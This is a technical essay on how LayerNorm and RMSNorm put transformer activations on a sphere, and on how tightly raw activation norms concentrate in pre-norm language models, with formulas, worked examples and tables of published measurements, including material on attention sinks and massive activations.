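# Layer normalization and the concentration of activation norms on a spherical shell

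## How LayerNorm and RMSNorm place vectors on a sphere

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) takes a list of numbers inside a neural network, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, apply LayerNorm or a simpler relative called RMSNorm at every layer, to the list of numbers that represents each word. A list of d numbers is also a vector, or point, in d-dimensional space. Both operations move every point to the same distance from the origin, so the results lie on a sphere. Researchers use this picture when they fit statistical models to a network's internal vectors, add a vector to change the network's behaviour, or flag unusual inputs by where their vectors fall.

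The picture of vectors on a sphere conflates two effects. Normalization fixes a vector's length by arithmetic, whatever the vector was before. Vectors that have not been normalized often have similar lengths too, because the lengths of random vectors in high-dimensional space tend to fall within a narrow range, but this is a statistical tendency that can fail. Only normalization guarantees the length, and it does so only at one particular point in the network, so the guarantee does not cover a measurement taken one step earlier or later.

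### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector of d numbers for each token, its hidden vector or activation. The dimension d is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token by itself. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. In most current models a block has the form

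$$h' = h + F(N(h)),$$

where h is the hidden vector, N the normalization and F the attention or feed-forward computation. The block normalizes a copy of h, computes something from the copy, and adds the result to the original. This is the pre-norm design. Nothing in the formula holds the length of h itself to any value, and in trained models that length varies. One last normalization follows the final block, just before the matrix that turns the vector into scores for the next token.

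The original transformer used post-norm, h' = N(h + F(h)), which normalizes the sum after every block. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard and attributes the change to exploding gradients in post-norm training. Xiong and colleagues provided the analysis behind this in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020). They studied gradients at the start of training and found that post-norm needs a warm-up phase with a small learning rate, while pre-norm can train without one.

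Pre-norm also has a drawback. According to *SiameseNorm* (2026), each block receives an input of regulated size but has to update a stream that keeps growing, so deeper blocks change the stream by a smaller and smaller proportion. Some large open models therefore normalize the output of each block as well as its input, h' = h + N(F(N(h))), an arrangement that Kim and colleagues named and analysed in *Peri-LN* (2025). This limits the size of each addition, but the sum of the additions still has no fixed length.

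### Two formulas and two spheres

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm as a way to shorten training. An earlier method, batch normalization, computes its means and variances over a batch of training examples; LayerNorm computes them from a single vector. For $h = (h_1, \dots, h_d)$ it takes the mean $\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i$ and the variance $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2$ of the vector's own coordinates and returns

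$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector whose coordinates all equal 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are vectors that the network learns, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm comes from Zhang and Sennrich's *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

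$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

The Llama models use RMSNorm, and GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. To show the geometry, we first set $\varepsilon = 0$, $\gamma = \mathbf{1}$ and $\beta = 0$.

LayerNorm then consists of two steps, a decomposition that Brody, Alon and Yahav gave in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023). The first step subtracts the mean. Since $\mathbf{1}$ has squared length d, the vector $\mu\mathbf{1} = \frac{h \cdot \mathbf{1}}{d}\mathbf{1}$ is exactly the part of h that points along $\mathbf{1}$. Subtracting it leaves

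$$Ph = h - \mu\mathbf{1}, \qquad P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

whose coordinates sum to zero. In other words, P projects h at a right angle onto the hyperplane of zero-sum vectors, which has d − 1 dimensions.

The second step divides by $\sigma$. The variance is the average squared coordinate of Ph, so $\sigma = \|Ph\| / \sqrt{d}$, and therefore

$$\frac{h - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Ph}{\|Ph\|}.$$

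The result always has length $\sqrt{d}$ and lies in the hyperplane. The hyperplane has $d - 1$ dimensions, so its points at a fixed distance from the origin form a sphere of dimension $d - 2$ (a sphere's dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along its surface). When $d = 3$, the hyperplane is a plane and the sphere is a circle.

RMSNorm rescales $h$ without subtracting its mean. It divides $h$ by $\|h\|/\sqrt{d}$, which gives $\sqrt{d}\,h/\|h\|$, a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ that points in the same direction as $h$. The outputs can land anywhere on a sphere of dimension $d - 1$ because they are not confined to a hyperplane.

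For example, the vector h = (3, 1, −1, 1) has dimension d = 4 and mean 1. Subtracting the mean gives (2, 0, −2, 0). The variance is (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, so LayerNorm divides by √2 and returns (√2, 0, −√2, 0). For RMSNorm, the mean square is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, and dividing h by √3 gives (√3, 1/√3, −1/√3, 1/√3). Both results have length √4 = 2, but RMSNorm keeps the direction of h, while LayerNorm turns it by about 35 degrees because h has a sizeable component along (1, 1, 1, 1).

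### What the normalization discards

Since LayerNorm removes the mean and then the scale, it cannot tell apart two vectors that differ only in those. For any positive number a and any number b,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(a\,h + b\,\mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h).$$

With a = 2 and b = 1, the example becomes (7, 3, −1, 3). Its mean is 3, the differences from the mean are (4, 0, −4, 0), and LayerNorm returns (√2, 0, −√2, 0) as before. RMSNorm cancels only the factor a, so its output changes from (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) for the original vector to roughly (1.70, 0.73, −0.24, 0.73). LayerNorm therefore removes two of the d degrees of freedom in h, the mean and the scale, while RMSNorm removes only the scale.

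The learned gain and bias cannot restore these numbers. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) explains why by comparing LayerNorm with batch normalization. Batch normalization uses one mean and one variance per coordinate, 2d numbers in all, which are the same for every input, so a network could learn a gain and a bias that undo it exactly. LayerNorm uses a new mean and variance for every vector, so no fixed set of 2d parameters can reverse it. In a pre-norm model, the block that works from the normalized copy has no access to the discarded numbers, but the residual stream still carries them, and they affect how much the block's output can change the stream's direction.

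### Epsilon

With $\varepsilon$ back in the denominator, the output falls slightly short of the sphere. For LayerNorm its length is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon/\sigma^2}},$$

and for RMSNorm the same expression holds with the mean square in place of $\sigma^2$. The usual default is $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. A vector with $\sigma^2 = 1$ then comes out short by five parts in a million, and one with $\sigma^2 = 0.001$ by half a percent. Only vectors whose variance is near $\varepsilon$ itself land well inside: at $\sigma^2 = \varepsilon$ the shortfall is 29 percent. In the extreme case of a vector proportional to $\mathbf{1}$, LayerNorm has nothing left to rescale and returns zero (plus the bias). Strictly speaking, then, the outputs occupy the interior of a ball and crowd near its surface, as Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, points out.

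*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) plots the lengths of vectors after the final normalization in two trained models, a small one with d = 64 and a Llama 3 model with d = 4,096. The lengths cluster just below the maximum in both models, more tightly in the larger one. The paper suggests that $\varepsilon$ probably has less effect in larger models. Once the length is divided by √d, the formula has no separate dependence on d, and both models used the same $\varepsilon$, so the difference must come from larger coordinates in the vectors that enter the larger model's final normalization. For most purposes one can ignore $\varepsilon$ in a large model.

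### The gain and the bias turn the sphere into an ellipsoid

The gain distorts the sphere much more. It stretches each coordinate by its own factor, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. For RMSNorm, the axes of the ellipsoid are the coordinate axes, with half-lengths $\sqrt{d}\,|\gamma_i|$. For LayerNorm, the stretching also tilts the hyperplane. If the coordinates of $y$ sum to zero and no $\gamma_i$ is zero, the stretched vector $\gamma \odot y$ is perpendicular to the vector with coordinates $1/\gamma_i$. The stretched vectors therefore lie on the slice that this tilted hyperplane cuts from the same ellipsoid. Riechers shows how to find the axes of the slice, which in general do not line up with the coordinate axes. The bias then shifts the whole shape away from the origin.

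Training normally starts with every gain equal to 1 and every bias equal to 0, so the outputs initially lie on the sphere. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves that, ignoring the bias, the set of possible outputs remains a sphere only if all the $|\gamma_i|$ are equal (for LayerNorm, this result requires at least three dimensions). Training generally doesn't keep them equal, so the outputs rarely stay on the sphere.

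For example, the LayerNorm outputs (√2, 0, −√2, 0) and (0, √2, 0, −√2), the second computed from the vector (1, 3, 1, −1), both have length 2. A gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) changes the first to (2√2, 0, −√2, 0), which has length √10 ≈ 3.16, and leaves the second unchanged, so the first is now about 58% longer than the second.

Finlayson and colleagues used the ellipsoid to identify which model had produced an output, and their test also checks the geometry in full-size models. The final normalization feeds a matrix that produces one score per vocabulary entry. A linear map sends an ellipsoid to an ellipsoid, so every list of scores a model can produce lies on one fixed ellipsoid specific to that model. The team collected outputs from four open models (Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss), undid the final matrix, bias and gain of each candidate model in turn, and measured how far the result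 was from the sphere. The model that had generated the output always came closest, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it, which would be unlikely to work if $\varepsilon$ or rounding moved the outputs far off the ellipsoid.

There is a sense in which the gain is only bookkeeping. What follows a normalization is, in nearly all cases, multiplication by a weight matrix. Write y for the vector before the gain, W for the matrix and c for the layer's own bias. Then

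$$W(\gamma \odot y + \beta) + c = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,y + (W\beta + c).$$

One can therefore multiply the gain into the weights once, add $W\beta$ to the layer's bias, and delete both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the normalization without changing the function the network computes. Interpretability researchers call this folding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the equations, which absorb the projection P in the same way. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) folds every normalization and then computes from the weights how strongly a transformer's parts are coupled. After folding, according to that paper, the only part of the normalization that still depends on the input is the factor 1/σ, a single number per token.

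Folding the gain into the next weight matrix leaves the network's outputs identical for every input, but it changes the lengths of the vectors that enter that matrix and the angles between them. A cosine between two vectors taken after the gain therefore depends partly on how the weights are stored. It can still be useful, since an unfolded gain shows which coordinates the normalization amplifies, but it differs from the cosine before the gain.

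### Three places to measure

For these reasons, a statement about an activation's norm (its Euclidean length) means little unless we know where the norm was measured. It can be measured in three places.

| Measuring point | The vector | Its norm | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | h, before the normalization | Not fixed in a pre-norm model | Anywhere |
| Normalized | After the normalization, before gain and bias | √d, minus a trace due to epsilon | Sphere of dimension d − 2 (LayerNorm) or d − 1 (RMSNorm) |
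| Scaled | After gain and bias | Varies from vector to vector | Shifted ellipsoid |

The phrase "the hidden state at layer 10" refers to different quantities in different models. In a pre-norm model such as Llama, it is the unnormalized vector passed between layers, while in a post-norm model such as BERT, it is the residual sum after normalization, including the gain and bias. Hidden-state norms are therefore not directly comparable across the two designs.

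A few recent designs are meant to keep the residual stream at a constant length. Zhang and colleagues' method takes each block's output, removes the part that points along the stream vector h, adds a fraction of the remainder to h, and rescales the sum (in the simplest variant, to the length h had before). The stream then keeps the same length from the first layer to the last, and each block can only rotate it. They trained small language models with 12, 24 and 36 layers on about 6.55 billion tokens and compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. On the FineWeb-Edu dataset, ordinary pre-norm did best at 12 layers, with 21.56 against 21.88 for the best spherical variant. At 24 layers, the simplest spherical variant reached 16.81, against 19.09 for Peri-LN, its closest competitor. At 36 layers the gap was smaller, with 16.98 against 17.18.

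The large gap in the middle is hard to trust, because every run used a single random seed and the spherical model did slightly worse with 36 layers than with 24. The runs do make it plausible that a small language model can do about as well with a stream of constant norm as with one whose norm is free to vary. This doesn't justify conclusions about existing pre-norm models, whose norm can vary and which may make use of that freedom.

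### How much the missing mean subtraction matters

LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ only in how they treat the component along $\mathbf{1}$, so they send hidden vectors to quite different points only if that component is large. To measure it, Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, recorded the vectors before and after every normalization, and computed the angle between each vector and $\mathbf{1}$. An angle of 90 degrees means that there is no mean to subtract. The table gives their averages over all layers, with standard deviations for the angles; the "after" columns refer to the normalization in front of the attention block.

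| Model | Normalization | Angle to **1** before | Angle to **1** after | √d | Mean norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.48° ± 3.20 | 89.95° ± 1.30 | 40.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.63° ± 1.84 | 88.85° ± 1.82 | 45.3 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.88° ± 1.84 | 88.74° ± 1.81 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.74° ± 1.68 | 89.59° ± 1.69 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
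| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.27° ± 1.58 | 89.02° ± 1.57 | 64.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.47° ± 0.15 | 89.48° ± 0.14 | 64.0 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.01° ± 0.15 | 90.15° ± 0.15 | 64.0 | 29.5 |

The "after" columns must contain activations taken after the gain and bias. Immediately after LayerNorm's division, every vector has length √d and is at exactly 90 degrees to $\mathbf{1}$, but the measured lengths are mostly far from √d and the angles vary by more than a degree. Another measurement in the same paper supports this reading. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors before and after normalization differ in direction by 19.6 degrees on average, although RMSNorm without its gain does not change a vector's direction. In GPT-Neo, the mean norm after the gain is about a seventh of √d, which contradicts Gupta and colleagues' claim that the gain and bias change the norms only marginally.

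The main finding is in the "before" column, which covers raw activations. In six of the seven models, these vectors are already nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$, including in both Llama models, which never subtract a mean. A vector at 88.2 degrees, one standard deviation from 90 for the smaller models, has about 0.1 percent of its squared length along $\mathbf{1}$, so subtracting that component barely changes the vector. The exception is GPT-2 XL, where the average angle is 101.5 degrees. At that angle, the component along $\mathbf{1}$ accounts for about 4 percent of the squared length, and subtracting it turns the vector by 11 to 12 degrees.

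Chance explains part of this. In high-dimensional space, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical deviation of 1/√d radians, or 0.9 degrees for d = 4,096. The angles vary somewhat more than that in the LayerNorm models and much less in the Llama models (0.15 degrees), so the vectors are not simply random with respect to $\mathbf{1}$. In the extended version of the paper, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added a control that the first version lacked. They trained pairs of models with the GPT-2 architecture on the same data, one with LayerNorm and one with RMSNorm, at four sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. At every checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter models, the hidden vectors were on average at 90 degrees to $\mathbf{1}$ under either normalization, and also at 90 degrees to two arbitrary comparison vectors, so $\mathbf{1}$ does not appear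 to be a special direction in these networks.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the mean subtraction is redundant and recommend RMSNorm, which requires less computation. For trained models of this kind, the conclusion looks sound on average. However, a few tokens could have a large mean without noticeably affecting an average over a million tokens, and no model in the study has more than 8 billion parameters. The conclusion also leaves open whether the subtraction ever helps a network learn. Brody and colleagues argue that it makes some attention computations easier.

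An algebraic argument shows that the choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm makes little difference once training is over. The residual stream is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of the blocks. If one subtracts the mean from the embedding and adjusts each block's output weights so that everything it adds has mean zero, the stream has mean zero throughout. The normalizations that follow would have removed the mean anyway, so the model's outputs stay the same. With no mean left to subtract, LayerNorm does exactly what RMSNorm does. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows that this works for every LayerNorm in a pre-norm transformer that, like GPT-2, has a normalization after its last block. Such a model is equivalent to an RMSNorm model whose stream stays in the zero-sum hyperplane. Its normalized activations have the same length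 √d as in other RMSNorm models, but they lie on a sphere with one dimension fewer, out of a thousand or more.

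## How tightly the norms of activations concentrate, and why

In a pre-norm model, raw activations from different prompts often have norms within a few percent of one another at a given layer, even though nothing fixes those norms. The usual measure of this spread is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. Normalized activations have a CV of zero, apart from the effect of epsilon. Published CVs for raw activations range from 0.5% to nearly 480%, and much of that range comes from the choice of tokens.

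### Normalization does not hold the stream's norm

Normalization itself explains the similar lengths in a post-norm model, up to the gain and bias, but not in a pre-norm model, where each block normalizes only its own copy of the residual vector h. If h were 100 times longer, the block would add the same output as before and pass on a vector still about 100 times too long. Guda (2026) writes in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that transformers apply LayerNorm or RMSNorm at layer boundaries, "explicitly constraining residual-stream norm", which is wrong for pre-norm models.

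Normalization does limit the stream's norm indirectly. Each block reads a vector of fixed length (up to the gain), so the size of its output has an upper bound that depends only on the weights. After ten layers the stream is the sum of an embedding and twenty such outputs, so its norm is bounded too. But this bound rises with every block, and it is a much weaker constraint than a constant norm.

How the norm actually changes depends on the angle between the stream and what a block adds to it. If f is the block's output, then

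$$\|h + f\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot f + \|f\|^2.$$

When f is perpendicular to h, their squared lengths add. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that after L independent outputs of length 1, the expected squared norm is L, so the norm grows like √L. When the outputs point along the stream, their lengths add and the norm grows in proportion to L. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), this can happen early in training, while the blocks' outputs still point in roughly the same direction as the token's embedding. The norm shrinks only when a block's output points against the stream enough that −2h·f is larger than ‖f‖².

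For a network with random initial weights, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* proves bounds on this growth. After l pre-norm layers, the expected squared norm is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d, while in a post-norm network it stays the same at every layer. With d = 4,096, these bounds imply that the norm grows from about 64 to between 264 and 448 after 32 pre-norm layers.

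The stream's norm also grows with depth in trained models. Adding a short vector to a long one barely changes its direction, so later blocks need larger outputs to have any influence. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* observes such growing outputs in trained models and suggests that the learned gain in front of each block supplies the extra scale, since regularization keeps the weights small. But *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers.

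Ordinary pre-norm does not hold the residual stream's norm fixed. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the norm's growth a well-known phenomenon of pre-norm transformers and lists designs that try to contain it. Layer-Norm Scaling, for instance, multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√(ℓ+1), and other methods cap the size of each update.

Because the blocks respond so little to the stream's overall scale, other parts of the training procedure determine it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, took a network near the peak of its activation scale and continued training it with and without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The median size of a coordinate kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11 percent over the same period with it, even at a constant learning rate. Two models with the same architecture can therefore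 have different norms because their developers chose different training settings.

### The thin shell

Activation norms can grow with depth and still be similar within each layer. The candidate explanation for this similarity is that high-dimensional random vectors tend to have similar norms, which is a case of concentration of measure.

Take a standard Gaussian vector, with d independent coordinates that each have mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared norm is a sum of d independent squares. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 4,096 this is 4,096 give or take 90.5. To get from the squared norm to the norm, note that a small change in r changes r² by about 2r times as much. The standard deviation of the norm is therefore about

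$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{2\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71,$$

whatever the dimension. The typical norm √d keeps growing with d while the spread stays at 0.71, so the CV falls as 1/√(2d). In 4,096 dimensions the norm is 64 with a standard deviation of 0.71, a CV of 1.1 percent.

Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around radius √(d − 1), even though the Gaussian density is highest at the origin, because hardly any volume lies near the origin. The volume between r and a slightly larger radius grows as $r^{d-1}$, while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$, and their product has a sharp peak at √(d − 1).

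Norms can also concentrate when the coordinates aren't Gaussian. Guda cites the general theorem from Vershynin's textbook *High-Dimensional Probability*, which gives a CV of order 1/√d for sub-Gaussian coordinates, meaning those with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The theorem also requires the coordinates to be independent, a condition Guda omits. Without independence, the conclusion can fail badly. If all 4,096 coordinates equal the same Gaussian number g, each coordinate is Gaussian, but the norm is 64|g|, which has a CV of 76 percent. A milder form of this problem occurs when the coordinates share a scale that varies between vectors. If every coordinate is 20 percent larger in magnitude in some vectors than in others, adding dimensions won't average out the difference.

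The coordinates of real activations are far from independent, so a useful formula has to allow for correlation and for a mean that isn't zero. Let h be Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and write h = μ + z. Then

$$\|h\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + 2\,\mu \cdot z + \|z\|^2.$$

The expected value is tr Σ + ‖μ‖², where tr Σ, the trace, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The middle term has variance 4μᵀΣμ. The last term is a sum of squares weighted by the variances along the principal axes of Σ, and its variance is 2 tr Σ². The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

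$$\mathrm{Var}\,\|h\|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2 + 4\,\mu^\top \Sigma \mu.$$

Taking the square root halves the relative spread, as before, which gives

$$\mathrm{CV} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2 + 4\,\mu^\top \Sigma \mu}}{2\,(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma + \|\mu\|^2)}.$$

With μ = 0 this reduces to $1/\sqrt{2D}$, where $D = (\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2 / \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2$ is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that share the variance. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, then D = k. The CV therefore depends on D, which can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. Activations with 4,096 coordinates that vary mainly along 50 directions would have a CV of 10 percent, nine times the value for independent coordinates.

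A large mean shrinks the CV again. With the same effective dimension of 50 and 4,096 coordinates, a mean that holds 90 percent of the expected squared norm has ‖μ‖² = 9 tr Σ. If the mean points along a direction of average variance, then μᵀΣμ = ‖μ‖² tr Σ / 4,096. In units where tr Σ = 1, the squared norm then has mean 10 and variance 2/50 + 36/4,096 ≈ 0.049. Its standard deviation is 0.22, so the CV of the norm is about 1.1 percent. If the mean instead points along one of 50 directions that carry all the variance equally, the CV is 4.4 percent, still less than half its value without a mean.

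The standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions also gives 1.1 percent, although it surrounds the origin on all sides and this distribution is a small cloud far from the origin. The cloud's points all have about the same norm because the cloud is small compared with its distance from the origin.

A low CV is therefore not evidence that activations are Gaussian. Vectors whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 have norm exactly √d and so a CV of zero, as do the outputs of RMSNorm without a gain. Projections of activations onto a line may also look Gaussian, for separate reasons. A very low CV can be evidence against a zero-mean Gaussian, whose CV is never much below 1/√(2d) because D can't exceed d.

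### Measurements at a single token position

Guda tested the thin-shell prediction directly on seven models, measuring the raw activation at the last token of 40 questions to be answered in one word. The table gives the CVs, averaged over layers, next to the value 1/√(2d) for independent Gaussian coordinates.

| Model | d | Measured CV | 1/√(2d) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 2,304 | 3.6% | 1.5% | 2.4 |
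| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 4,096 | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.9 |
| Llama 8B, base | 4,096 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4,096 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.8 |
| Gemma 27B, instruction-tuned | 4,608 | 2.7% | 1.0% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 14B, instruction-tuned | 5,120 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 2.3 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 8,192 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.2 |

Guda counts a model as passing if its CV is less than three times the independent value and it meets two looser conditions. The 70B model exceeds that CV limit, but Guda passes it, attributing the high CV to the 4-bit precision at which it ran. A power law fitted to the CVs has an exponent of −0.50 ± 0.18, consistent with the theoretical −0.5. But the fit excludes the base model and the quantized 70B model, leaving five models whose dimensions span only a factor of about two. Refitting the published values with the 70B model included gives an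 exponent of about −0.34.

The norms in this experiment are clearly similar, but it is less clear that the thin shell is the reason. If the activations had zero mean, CVs of 2.3 to 3.6 percent would imply effective dimensions of roughly 400 to 950. Elsewhere in the same paper, Guda finds that the differences between these prompts have an average effective dimension of 4, after removing the direction of the predicted token. A zero-mean Gaussian with an effective dimension of 4 would have a CV of about 35 percent. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the activations share a large mean, which by the formula above would need to hold more than nine tenths of the squared norm. This is plausible because the published examples all end with near-identical instructions and the words "Final answer:", so the measured token is probably the same colon each time, preceded by similar text.

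More varied prompts give a wider range. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, used the last token of 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They report CVs between 2.5 and 7.3 percent for the four models in their main experiments. They also give the lowest and highest single-layer CV for each of those models and four others.

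| Model | Layers 0–2 | Layer 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2–13.4% | 1.7–8.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4–12.3% | 3.5–8.1% |
| Falcon 7B | 10.8–16.5% | 2.1–8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1–4.3% | 1.8–3.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.8–11.5% | 5.4–12.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.6–2.9% | 2.2–14.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.1–8.4% | 0.5–7.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.4–2.9% | 1.7–4.4% |

In most of these models the first layers have the widest spread, but GPT-OSS reverses the order. The CV of 0.5 percent in one layer of Llama 3.2 1B is lower than a zero-mean Gaussian could produce, because in that model's 2,048 dimensions the Gaussian's CV would be at least about 1.6 percent. The thin shell of a distribution centred on the origin therefore doesn't explain why the norms in that layer are so similar.

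TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so each question recurs about seven times in this sample with different answers, and all the texts are short and in the same style. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) uses ten collections of text, including news, stories, scientific papers and computer code. It measures seven models at every layer and gives detailed figures for the layer at 75 percent of the depth. The table shows the paper's averages over the ten collections for three choices of token.

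| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

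At the last prompt token, activation norms in the Llama and Qwen models have coefficients of variation (CVs) of 6 to 9 percent. The norms are similar, but in the 8B models their spread is seven to eight times what independent Gaussian coordinates would give. The CV also depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it is 5.2 percent on biomedical questions and 13.2 percent on news articles. In every model, the CV is smallest after the final block.

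Gemma 2 9B is an unexplained exception. Its CV at the last prompt token averages 52.7 percent, ranging from 17 percent on biomedical questions to 88 percent on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to what they call Gemma's post-norm architecture, although Gemma 2 uses the *Peri-LN* arrangement, which leaves the residual stream unnormalized. Other measurements make their explanation doubtful. Gemma 2 2B has the same arrangement, but Dalili and colleagues found a CV of at most 12.8 percent in any of its layers on TruthfulQA, where Aparin and Gaintseva found 51 percent for the 9B model. Guda found 2.7 percent for a 27B Gemma. The 9B model's CV is also much lower for the tokens it generates than for the last prompt tokens, 21 against 53 percent, which would be surprising if the architecture alone spread the norms out. The particular tokens that end the prompts may be responsible,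 but nobody has isolated the cause.

At a single position and layer, the activation norms in most models have a coefficient of variation of a few percent to about 15 percent. This spread is small enough for many purposes, but it is much larger than the spread of norms for a 4,096-dimensional standard Gaussian.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

In the second column of Aparin and Gaintseva's table, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the same models rises to between 100 and 480 percent. This is mainly because the first token of the prompt can have a far larger norm than the other tokens in the Llama and Qwen models.

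This token acts as an attention sink. Each attention head distributes its weight over the tokens it can attend to, and the weights must sum to one, so when none of those tokens is useful to the head, the weight collects on one that carries little content. This is usually the first token, because it is the only one that all later tokens can attend to, but McClendon and colleagues found that the sink can also be a later token, such as punctuation or another delimiter.

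At the sink, a few coordinates of the raw activation have very large values. A widely used definition, from a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, calls a coordinate a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. According to the summary of that study in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026), the same few coordinates are involved for every input, appear within the first few layers, and stay almost constant through the rest of the network. The study also found that setting even the largest of them to zero makes the model collapse.

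A single coordinate of this kind can account for almost all of a token's norm. Suppose an ordinary token has 4,096 coordinates with a typical size of 1, which gives it a norm of 64. If the first token is similar except for one coordinate of 1,000, its norm is √(4,096 + 1,000,000) ≈ 1,002, about sixteen times as large.

Because the large coordinate barely changes between inputs, it acts as an extreme case of a shared mean. If the remaining coordinates of that first token vary along only 50 effective directions, their own norm has a CV of 10 percent, but including the constant 1,000 lowers the CV of the full norm to 0.04 percent. Guda correctly points out that massive activations contribute little variance because they are so constant. For the same reason, a tight norm at a token with a massive activation is due to that one coordinate and is almost no evidence about the other 4,095. The CV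 at the first token can also be misleadingly low for a simpler reason. In a language model that reads from left to right, the activation at the first position doesn't depend on any later token, so if every prompt opens with the same start-of-text marker, that activation is identical for all prompts and the CV of its norm is exactly zero.

Why training produces such large norms is still an open question. One proposal is that they reduce the gradient reaching the sink in the backward pass, when training computes how the loss depends on each activation. The blocks respond to the direction of h and hardly at all to its length, but the derivative of the normalization contains a factor of one over the root mean square of the coordinates, so a long vector receives a weak gradient. Later tokens all attend to the sink and send gradients back to it, and a large norm there reduces the total.

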